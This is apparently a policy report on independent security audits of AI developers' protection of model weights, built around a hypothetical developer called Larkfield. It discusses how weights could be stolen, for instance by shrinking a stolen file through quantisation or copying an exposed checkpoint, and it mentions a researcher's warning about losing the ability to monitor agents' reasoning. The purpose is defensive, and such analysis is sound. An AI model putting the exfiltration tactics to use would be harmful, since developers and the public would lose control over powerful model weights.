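Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and US agencies look for FedRAMP authorisation when they buy cloud services, so a developer will often already have one or more of these. They can save an assessor a good deal of work because each involves an outsider checking basics such as logins and software updates, but none of them focuses on the theft of model weights.

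| Standard | Who chooses the controls | What the assessor tests | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The company, to meet criteria set by the American accountants' institute | Whether the controls have a suitable design and exist on one date | Whether staff followed them on any other day |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same | The design, and whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months | Whether a skilled attacker could get around them; whether any of them deals with copying weights |
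| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company, after assessing its own risks and explaining which of the standard's 93 reference controls it left out | Whether the company runs a working system for managing security risks | Whether the company judged the risk of weight theft correctly; how well any one control resists attack |
| FedRAMP | The US government, which sets a list for each level of potential harm | The listed controls, with vulnerability scans and a penetration test | Whether weights outside the authorised service are safe; whether a top state attacker would fail |

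For a SOC 2 Type I report on Larkfield dated 30 June, an auditor could confirm that the two-person approval rule existed and made sense. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor would also check a sample of the weight copies made in those months for both approvals. The Type II report is better evidence. It also lists the exceptions the auditor found, which a customer should read even when the overall opinion is favourable.

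However, both types share a weakness. If Larkfield's list of controls has a general rule on access to production servers but nothing on copying weights, the auditor will test only the general rule. Larkfield could then get a clean report without anyone checking the copies of the weights in its research cluster.

ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose which parts of its business the certificate covers. A developer could certify the division that sells its chatbot and leave out the one that trains its models. The certificate states its scope, usually in a sentence or two, and a reader concerned about the security of model weights can check there first.

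FedRAMP gives the company the least freedom, because the government picks the controls from the NIST catalogue. The strictest traditional list, known as High, has about 410. But the programme sets the level by how much harm a breach of federal data or services would do, and a company could hold very valuable weights while handling only routine government data. RAND includes compliance with FedRAMP High as one item among dozens at SL4, which seems about right. It is useful evidence that a developer runs its systems carefully, but it can't stand in for the hardware limits or the attempts to extract the weights. (The extension of FedRAMP that Mitch and colleagues sketched for AI developers would be a new scheme.)

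### Abstraction errors

An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified picture as if it were enough to judge the overall risk. One of their examples is a developer whose public API has strong authentication, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but whose weight storage and training systems are comparatively exposed.

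Suppose Larkfield keeps a complete checkpoint of Heron on its research cluster, in a folder that every engineer can read. It hires a penetration tester to attack Heron's API for two weeks. The tester can't get past the gateway and reports that the API has no serious weaknesses, and Larkfield's board takes this to mean that Heron is safe. The report is accurate, but someone who wants to steal the weights has little reason to attack the API when they could copy the checkpoint without going through the gateway.

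Audit scopes sometimes exclude a group of systems or people for reasons that sound sensible, but that group turns out to have access to the model weights. This is more common than excluding weight storage by name, which is rare.

Audits often exclude internal deployments because no customer uses them. Yet a developer's staff may work with a new model for months before launch, through tools that have broader permissions than the public product. An audit of only the public services would miss this model, which is the one a thief would most want. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks riskier ones. They also mention custom weights that a developer has transferred to a customer's data centre, which even a perfect audit of the developer's own servers would not find.

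Audits of AI developers leave out cloud partners because those partners have audits of their own. A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls and leave the reader to consult the supplier's report. This works if the two reports together cover all the relevant controls. But the cloud host's auditor may assume that Larkfield manages the keys that decrypt the weights, while Larkfield's auditor assumes that the host does. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, treats security as a responsibility shared between the operator, the tenants and the owners of the models, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A scope statement should name the party responsible for each duty, including duties at the boundary between parties.

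A new European specification may help with the host's share. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the standards body ETSI prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and wants shared AI chips to keep each customer's work separate. An assessor can test both. But the requirements apply to the platform, so a developer could still leave a copy of its weights unprotected on one that met them all.

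Assessors who set the scope from a list of employees tend to leave out contractors. In the Mythos case, an assessor who asked for every account that could reach the model, regardless of who employed the account holder, would have had a better chance of noticing the contractor's login.

### The case for a narrow scope

One good reason not to audit everything is cost. If an assessor spent half a day on each of RAND's 262 controls for SL3, one pass would take 131 working days, not counting any serious attempt to break in. If a complete audit were the only option, a smaller developer might reasonably choose to have none.

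A wide audit is also slow. Developers keep changing their software, filters and permissions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. By the time an assessor finishes the last system on a long list, the findings about the first may no longer hold. A two-week test of one system gives the developer results that still describe the running system.

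The strongest argument for a narrow scope is probably that it allows a deeper audit. An assessor with 20 days to audit ten systems has two days for each, which is enough to read the policies and run some automated scans. With 20 days for the weight storage alone, the same assessor could study the code, trace each route by which someone might copy the weights out, and try the most promising ones. If the storage has a subtle flaw, only the narrower audit is likely to find it.

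Brundage and colleagues accept that an individual audit may focus on one component, as long as the auditor relates the conclusions to the whole company. One way to do this is to take an inventory before testing. Larkfield's assessor could spend the first few days tracing every copy of Heron's weights and everyone who can access them, and the rest of the time attacking the copy that looks easiest to steal. If Larkfield can afford only a test of the public API, the report should name the API in its title and list the copies of Heron that nobody examined.

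## Choosing an assessor who is competent and independent

To test the claim, Larkfield needs an assessor who is able to find an unapproved copy of Heron's weights and willing to report it. Larkfield's customers can't easily judge either quality from outside, and willingness is harder to check in advance.

### The skills the work needs

The claim in Larkfield's scope statement calls for at least five kinds of expertise.

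| Specialism | What the assessor would have to work out at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Cloud security | Which accounts can read the weights, either directly or by borrowing another account's permissions |
| Hardware | Whether someone who controls a server, or can touch it, could read the weights out of its memory |
| Cryptography | Who can use the keys that decrypt the weights, and whether anyone could forge the signed evidence of what software a server is running |
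| Insider risk | Whether the two approvers are really independent, and whether people who change jobs lose their old access |
| Machine-learning systems | Where training runs leave checkpoints, and which altered copies of Heron would be worth stealing |

A machine-learning engineer who has run large models would probably see a reason to change Larkfield's test that an excellent network tester might miss. Larkfield asked for attempts to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. But if it stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a thief who got onto a server could first round every number to four bits. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly less capable. Two terabytes would become 500 gigabytes, which would take about 58 days to copy out at 100 kilobytes a second instead of 231.

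Few firms have all five kinds of specialist because people learn these subjects in different careers. Cloud testers are the easiest to find, since almost every large business needs them. Chip-security specialists tend to work for chip makers, universities or governments, and insider-risk specialists often come from investigations or intelligence work. Most of the leading experts on serving large models work for AI developers, and those who have left may still own shares in their old employer.

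Realistically, Larkfield will need a lead firm with subcontractors. It should ask for the names of the individuals who will do the work, because a firm can win a contract on the reputation of its senior experts and then send junior staff. The audit report should also state who examined what. If nobody on the team could assess the hardware, the report should say that its conclusion about hardware relies on Larkfield's own account.

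An assessor also has to protect what it learns, since its notes would help a thief. Some evaluators have let outsiders check their security. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an outside auditor's report on the security controls of the platform where METR runs its evaluations. As a Type I report, it covers only the design of those controls as of August 1, 2025. Larkfield could reasonably ask any assessor for at least this level of outside review.

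### How vetting schemes work

Larkfield doesn't have to judge all of this alone. For years, accreditation bodies have checked the competence and independence of security assessors and formally approved those who qualify, mainly for testing ordinary corporate systems.

CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. A company submits its methods, its procedures for protecting clients' data, and evidence about its staff. It also signs a code of conduct, and CREST can suspend or expel it for breaking the code. Individuals take practical exams in which they attack test systems, and they must renew their certificates. The exams are useful but imperfect evidence of skill. In 2020 CREST opened an investigation after apparent crib sheets for some of them turned up online.

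Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, regulators also supervise the work itself. Important financial firms undergo threat-led red team exercises, for which they hire CREST-accredited providers to research their likely attackers and then imitate them. Regulators take part from the choice of targets to the plan for repairs, so they can see whether the testers did a serious job, which the client may be unable to judge or may prefer not to know.

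FedRAMP uses accredited firms to assess cloud services. The accreditation body A2LA checks each firm against an international standard for inspection bodies and FedRAMP's own requirements for staff and methods, then re-examines it regularly. FedRAMP can demand improvements from a firm or withdraw its recognition. A firm that has advised a cloud company on a service can't also assess that service. But the cloud company still picks its assessor from the approved list and pays it.

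California's AB 1405, as the bill stood in 2025, would create a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol by giving the state information about themselves, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. This would make auditors easier to find and complain about, but it would not test their competence. The separate approval scheme under SB 813 could go further and test technical skill.

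The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, wrote a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. These are good conditions for any audit, but an evaluator could meet all of them without knowing how to break into a server.

The other is AVERI, a research institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. AVERI wants formal accreditation for AI auditors and a body that oversees them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has filled that role in American financial auditing since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Its inspectors reopen the files on completed audits and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion, and the board can fine an audit firm or ban it from the work. A similar inspector for AI could reopen the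 Larkfield file and check whether the assessor examined every recorded copy of the weights or only a convenient few. For AI, this is still a proposal, and it would need inspectors with the same scarce skills as the assessors.

| Scheme | Test of security skill | What a developer would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| CREST | Practical exams and a review of the company | Experience with AI systems |
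| CBEST | CREST accreditation, with regulators following the work | The same; the scheme serves only the financial sector |
| FedRAMP | Review of staff and methods for assessing cloud services | Ability to imitate a determined thief |
| AB 1405 registry | None | All technical skill |
| SB 813 approval | Criteria not yet written | Depends on the criteria |
| AEF-1 | None | All security skill |
| AVERI's proposals | Would depend on the accrediting body | Everything, until such a body exists |

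No current scheme tests both security skill and knowledge of AI systems. The main standard written for AI evaluators leaves out security skill. Until a scheme covers both, Larkfield's best option is probably a CREST-accredited lead firm with a machine-learning engineer on the team.

### When the developer picks and pays

Even a skilled assessor may hesitate to report a finding that could lose it next year's contract. An assessor constantly has to decide how hard to press for a missing log, or whether a weakness is serious or moderate, and could settle every doubt in the client's favour without writing anything false. The Illinois rules on auditors' independence don't remove this pressure, because the company still chooses who does the next audit.

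Evaluators' need for access creates a similar pressure. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argues that developers can control this access, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. According to the same article, METR and Redwood Research disclosed after investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, although they stood by its findings.

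METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though developers give it access and tokens that it also uses for research and engineering. Refusing payment therefore removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on developers, because it can't do its work if none of them invite it back.

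### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently makes them more honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors already needed official certification, a form of accreditation.

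The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under a new system, leaving the rest as they were. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones.
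- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors at the other plants reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where someone making up a number would put it.

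Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, which suggests that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' characters or skills. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

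The treated plants got all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Someone who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

### What carries over to security

The incentive is the same in AI auditing. A developer that can choose its assessor can look for a lenient one, and an assessor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The evidence from Gujarat also suggests that certifying auditors isn't enough when the company being audited picks and pays them. This is a warning for California's registry and for any accreditation scheme that only lists approved firms.

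The re-checks carry over less well to security testing, where results vary much more between testers. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and should get a similar number. But if Larkfield's assessor finds no way to steal the dummy file and a second tester finds one, the first may have been lazy, dishonest or just unlucky. Paying assessors according to whether a second tester agrees would punish honest misses and might encourage everyone to look in the same obvious places.

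Re-checks would work better on the records. Each copy of the weights either has two approvals or doesn't, so a second assessor who checks a random fifth of the copies should reach nearly the same answer as the first. The second assessor could also compare the first assessor's report with Larkfield's logs to confirm that the attacks it describes were made.

Random assignment is harder still. Gujarat had enough interchangeable auditors to draw from, but frontier developers have few qualified assessors available, and they would have to give an unfamiliar firm access to some of their most sensitive systems. As a compromise, Larkfield could veto firms with a real conflict of interest, such as one that also works on a rival's product, and someone else could draw a name from those left. Before the draw, Larkfield could pay the fee into an account it doesn't control.

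The largest difference may be enforcement. A regulator could fine the Gujarat plants or order them to close, so an honest audit could get a polluting plant penalized. Nobody has that power over most AI developers' security. An honest report that only the developer reads might change little, although a board that takes it seriously could still order repairs.

A central fund is the part of the Gujarat system that AI companies could copy soonest. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That is a practical way to start, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so unless outsiders control the selection, the companies would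 still be choosing their assessors as a group.

Investors are another possible source of demand for audits. Brundage argues in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that people making very large investments may want audits to avoid taking on unknown risks. He adds that a publicly traded developer could face lawsuits if something went wrong and it had hired no auditor. An investor deciding whether to buy benefits from learning about problems early, so it has less reason than the developer to prefer a lenient assessor. After buying, it may be less keen to have those problems published.

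### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the lead. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

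The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also offers its clients teams of Claude experts, and it launched a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic. A damaging report on Claude could make the expert teams and Cyber.AI harder to sell.

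Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks weak compared with the Gujarat system. Anthropic picked Accenture and pays it directly, and the companies have not announced an outside body to re-check Accenture's work. Accenture also can't count on being able to publish a bad result if Anthropic objects. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other.

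On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, one of which is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but nobody has alleged that Accenture is paid that way.

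Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and summarised in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, include expertise in frontier models, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Evaluators should also own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

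Whether Accenture passes the test of financial dependence depends on whether the test covers the whole company or only Faculty, the unit doing the evaluating. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal annual payments of $200 million, Accenture could lose that income without much trouble, since its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion. Faculty is far smaller. ChannelNews' *Anthropic et Accenture vont investir 2 milliards de dollars* reports that it brought more than 400 AI specialists when Accenture completed its purchase in March. Spread over 400 people, $200 million a year is $500,000 each, which would make Anthropic an extremely important client for Faculty. The companies haven't published how they will spend the money, so the real dependence could be much lower.

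Anthropic partly agrees with the criticism. It is funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but believes pooled or government sources should fund it in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

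This is a fair answer on funding, since no pooled or government source exists yet and waiting for one could mean going years without an evaluator. But it doesn't address the other business, because Accenture would still be selling Claude to its clients even if a government fund paid for all of Faculty's work.

Anthropic has since brought in METR on better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It would be hard to find experts on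 frontier models who have no friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them. Such ties call for disclosure and a second assessor, but they seem a weaker reason to exclude an assessor than selling the client's product.

Accenture's announced work is to attack and evaluate models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in assessing what models can do. None of this is an infrastructure audit. Accenture's large security business might also be able to examine servers. If Anthropic gave it that job, readers of its report would need to know whether Anthropic's defences used Cyber.AI or anything else Accenture had helped to build.

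### What strict vetting costs

Strict rules on independence would exclude many of the firms large enough for the work. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to about 470,000 staff, and PwC became a reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Under the researchers' letter, Deloitte would not be an obvious choice to assess Anthropic, nor PwC to assess OpenAI, and a strict reading would bar both firms from assessing any frontier developer.

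Protecting trade secrets shrinks the supply of assessors further. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it would leave an evaluator with only one such client, and therefore more to lose by offending it. It would be better for evaluators to assign a separate team to each developer. METR already works this way at Anthropic, where even METR researchers on other projects with the company can't see the embedded team's work.

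Accreditation also takes time and money. A firm has to put staff through exams, document its methods and submit to inspection before it earns anything from the approved work, and it will try to recover the cost from clients. With only a few approved firms, clients have little bargaining power and may wait months for a team. This would be much harder on a developer of Larkfield's size than on OpenAI. But high fees can pay for better work. The Gujarat researchers paid auditors more than the going rate, partly so that the auditors could afford to take the measurements properly.

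Slow entry for new firms may be especially harmful in this field because the techniques change so quickly. The people who found ways into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 worked for startups, and a scheme that required five years of accounts and a long list of references could keep out firms like Hacktron and Cathedral. These firms have shown that they can break into an AI company, but that isn't evidence that they can assess how a company manages encryption keys or vets its staff.

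Provisional approval would let new firms start with limited access. Anthropic does something similar with its three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started with a pilot review and is now examining one chapter of a risk report. After that, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so a new firm that wants more access has to please the company it is assessing. An accrediting body would be a better judge of when the firm is ready.

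## Giving the assessor access without weakening security

To test Larkfield's claim, the assessor has to learn where every copy of Heron's weights is, how the company protects it and which logins can reach it. A thief would want the same information. Seeing more of it lets the assessor confirm more, but also makes the assessor a more attractive target and increases the risk of an accidental leak.

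OpenAI's staff disagreed over how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, a researcher who worked with METR, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

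Glaese had reason to be cautious. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this leak among other cases. Korbak's worry was also reasonable, since an investigator who sees only selected records depends on whoever selected them.

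### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lower levels and checks more of it directly at the higher ones. They forecast the readiness dates in January 2026 and call the costs loose estimates.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
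|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model; selected documents; the company's written statements | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents | A full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings |
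| Methods | The auditor's own tests; document review; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; comparing policy with practice | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware itself; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Glaring gaps in policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
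| Cannot detect | Staff ignoring the documented rules; any intentional concealment | Problems in parts nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; tampered chips | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |
| Readiness | Ready | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

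A level describes the audit rather than the developer, so an AAL-3 audit could find very poor security, and readers would have good reason to believe that finding.

An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor no longer assumes most of this. Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, though they concede that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

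The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic probably provides much of the information that AAL-2 requires. But reaching AAL-2 also depends on what the assessor does with that information, such as confirming that the system being examined is the one customers use.

### AAL-1 and AAL-2 for infrastructure

Most of the access that Brundage and colleagues list concerns models. For example, an AAL-1 auditor can switch a model's safety filters on and off, which reveals little about who can copy a file from a server. The next table adapts the two lower levels to Larkfield's infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues did not propose this version, and another assessor might reasonably assign access to the levels differently.

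| Evidence | At AAL-1 | At AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | Larkfield's diagrams and its list of weight copies | The same, which the assessor compares with the running systems |
| Cloud configuration | An export that Larkfield's staff prepare | A read-only account that lets the assessor look up any setting in scope |
| Source code | A walkthrough with an engineer | The code for approvals, weight storage and the build system, with proof that this version is running |
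| Access logs | A sample that Larkfield picks | The full logs for the period, from which the assessor picks |
| Staff interviews | The head of security and a few managers | Engineers, administrators and contractors whom the assessor picks |

Suppose an engineer copied a checkpoint of Heron to the research cluster in March without approval. An AAL-1 assessor reads Larkfield's approval records, where every entry has two names. The March copy isn't there because nobody requested approval for it. An AAL-2 assessor compares those records with the storage system's own log and finds the unapproved copy. If the engineer had also deleted the log entry, the AAL-2 assessor might well miss the copy too. In its scope statement, Larkfield promises the assessor every recorded copy and the system settings on three dates, which requires roughly AAL-2.

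The risk of read-only access depends on what the account can read. Amazon's cloud offers a standard set of permissions called ReadOnlyAccess, which lets the holder download stored files as well as view settings. An assessor with these permissions could download the weights without anyone else's help, unless the weights were encrypted with a separate key that the assessor couldn't use. Without that protection, the audit itself would create a security weakness. A narrower set called SecurityAudit is meant for reviewing settings and would suit Larkfield better.

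### Assessors as targets

In 2026 someone stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks. The thief used model credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had supplied for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Then, in early May, attackers began a sustained campaign against METR's systems, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, according to its *Updates*.

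METR responded by tightening its rules on putting credentials on outside machines and requiring a security review before researchers release applications publicly. It also added spending alerts to keys where it could. These are ordinary precautions, yet METR, a specialist in AI risk, adopted some of them only after an attack. An evaluator that works with several developers is an especially attractive target, because one break-in might give the attacker a way into all of them.

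The RUSI framework is the most detailed attempt so far to match such risks with protections. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, some of them from AI developers, and Google supported the project. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
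- bypassing of its safety controls
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of the evaluator's credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

They rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Only access to the inference infrastructure is rated high for both stolen credentials and lingering access. They rate it high for lingering access because they consider it the hardest kind to detect and revoke. For instance, an assessor might have a login, a network connection and a key for a monitoring tool, and the developer has to remember to cancel all three.

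The ratings are expert judgements about evaluating closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private), so an infrastructure assessor should adjust them. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through infrastructure access as only medium. Their example is a side-channel attack, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as a machine's timing or power use. If Larkfield's assessor had a login that could open the weight storage directly, the risk of theft would surely be high.

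### Accounts, rooms and records

Since stolen and forgotten logins are the main danger, Larkfield should start with the assessor's accounts. Each account should give access only to the systems under examination, require a hardware security key and expire automatically. If METR's key had expired after one working day, the thief could have used it for hours instead of three weeks, unless they could also renew it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant evaluation accounts. Automatic expiry is more reliable, because a checklist works only if someone uses it.

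The assessor could read the most sensitive material, such as the code that handles encryption keys, in a room at Larkfield on a computer with no internet connection. This makes a large leak much harder, though people can still remember what they read. It also slows the work, because the assessor can't use their own analysis tools unless Larkfield installs them, and specialists have to travel. Illinois allows developers to insist on this for documents, but the arrangement would be excessive for a diagram that every engineer at Larkfield can open from home.

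A developer-owned laptop is a good compromise for most other material. Larkfield can encrypt it, block file transfers and wipe it remotely, and the assessor doesn't have to store Larkfield's secrets on their own network. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic already use company hardware. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters report. An infrastructure assessor could accept similar limits without losing much, since they don't need to read a customer's conversation to check who has permission to open it.

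The assessor's own machines still need protection because they will hold notes and draft findings. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and no control of any kind to the evaluator alone, which seems to understate the evaluator's part. They do recommend that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes measures a developer could look for, such as phishing-resistant logins, approved devices, a list of permitted applications, and limits that let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access.

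Splitting the assessor's team limits how much any one leak can reveal. One group might examine the cloud accounts and another the weight storage. But an attacker may be able to reach the weights by combining flaws in both. For example, the first group might find that a contractor can borrow an engineer's permissions and consider it a minor flaw, while the second finds that engineers can read a checkpoint and assumes that all engineers are trusted employees. Neither group would realize that the contractor could read the checkpoint. The lead assessor should therefore see all the findings and have the strictest protection. Brundage and colleagues also describe "clean teams", which companies use in mergers. Their members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest, such as advising a rival.

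Larkfield will want to log what the assessor does, so that it can spot a stolen account or investigate a leak. But the log also shows where the assessor is looking, and a manager worried about the findings could use it to fix or hide problems before the assessor reaches them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Larkfield could send the log to a separate store that its engineers can't open, with automatic alerts for dangerous actions such as a large download. During the audit, a small security group could open the full log only if it suspected a breach, and would have to tell the assessor. The assessor should get a copy of the log at the end, since it may be the best defence against a false accusation.

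The contract must also specify what happens to the evidence. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses that require evaluators to destroy data, and this is sensible for a working method of stealing weights. But if the assessor destroys everything, nobody can later check whether the conclusions were justified. Larkfield could keep the original logs in a sealed archive while the assessor keeps a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later inspector could use the hashes to confirm that the archive is intact. The assessor would keep details of unrepaired flaws until the fix review and then delete them.

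Technology may eventually reduce how much developers and assessors need to trust each other. Software called PySyft lets an outsider run an agreed analysis inside a protected area of a chip, so neither side has to show its material to the other. Larkfield's assessor could in principle use something similar to count unapproved copies without reading the rest of the log. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

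None of these arrangements works if the developer can refuse access without consequence. Brundage and colleagues propose quick mediation for disputes and recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification. Larkfield's scope statement provides for "no conclusion" where logs are missing, which is fair if, for example, a disk failed. If the logs exist and Larkfield won't show them, the assessor should report the refusal and count it against the claim.

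### When staff talk to the assessor

An engineer at Larkfield may know that colleagues approve each other's copies of the weights without reviewing them. The logs would show two approvals for each copy, so the assessor will probably learn of the habit only if the engineer feels free to mention it.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the logs. The investigators examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt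 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in a public letter. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. It hasn't said publicly what they mishandled. It later said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

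The researchers call the explanation a pretext. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says he was told on the exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

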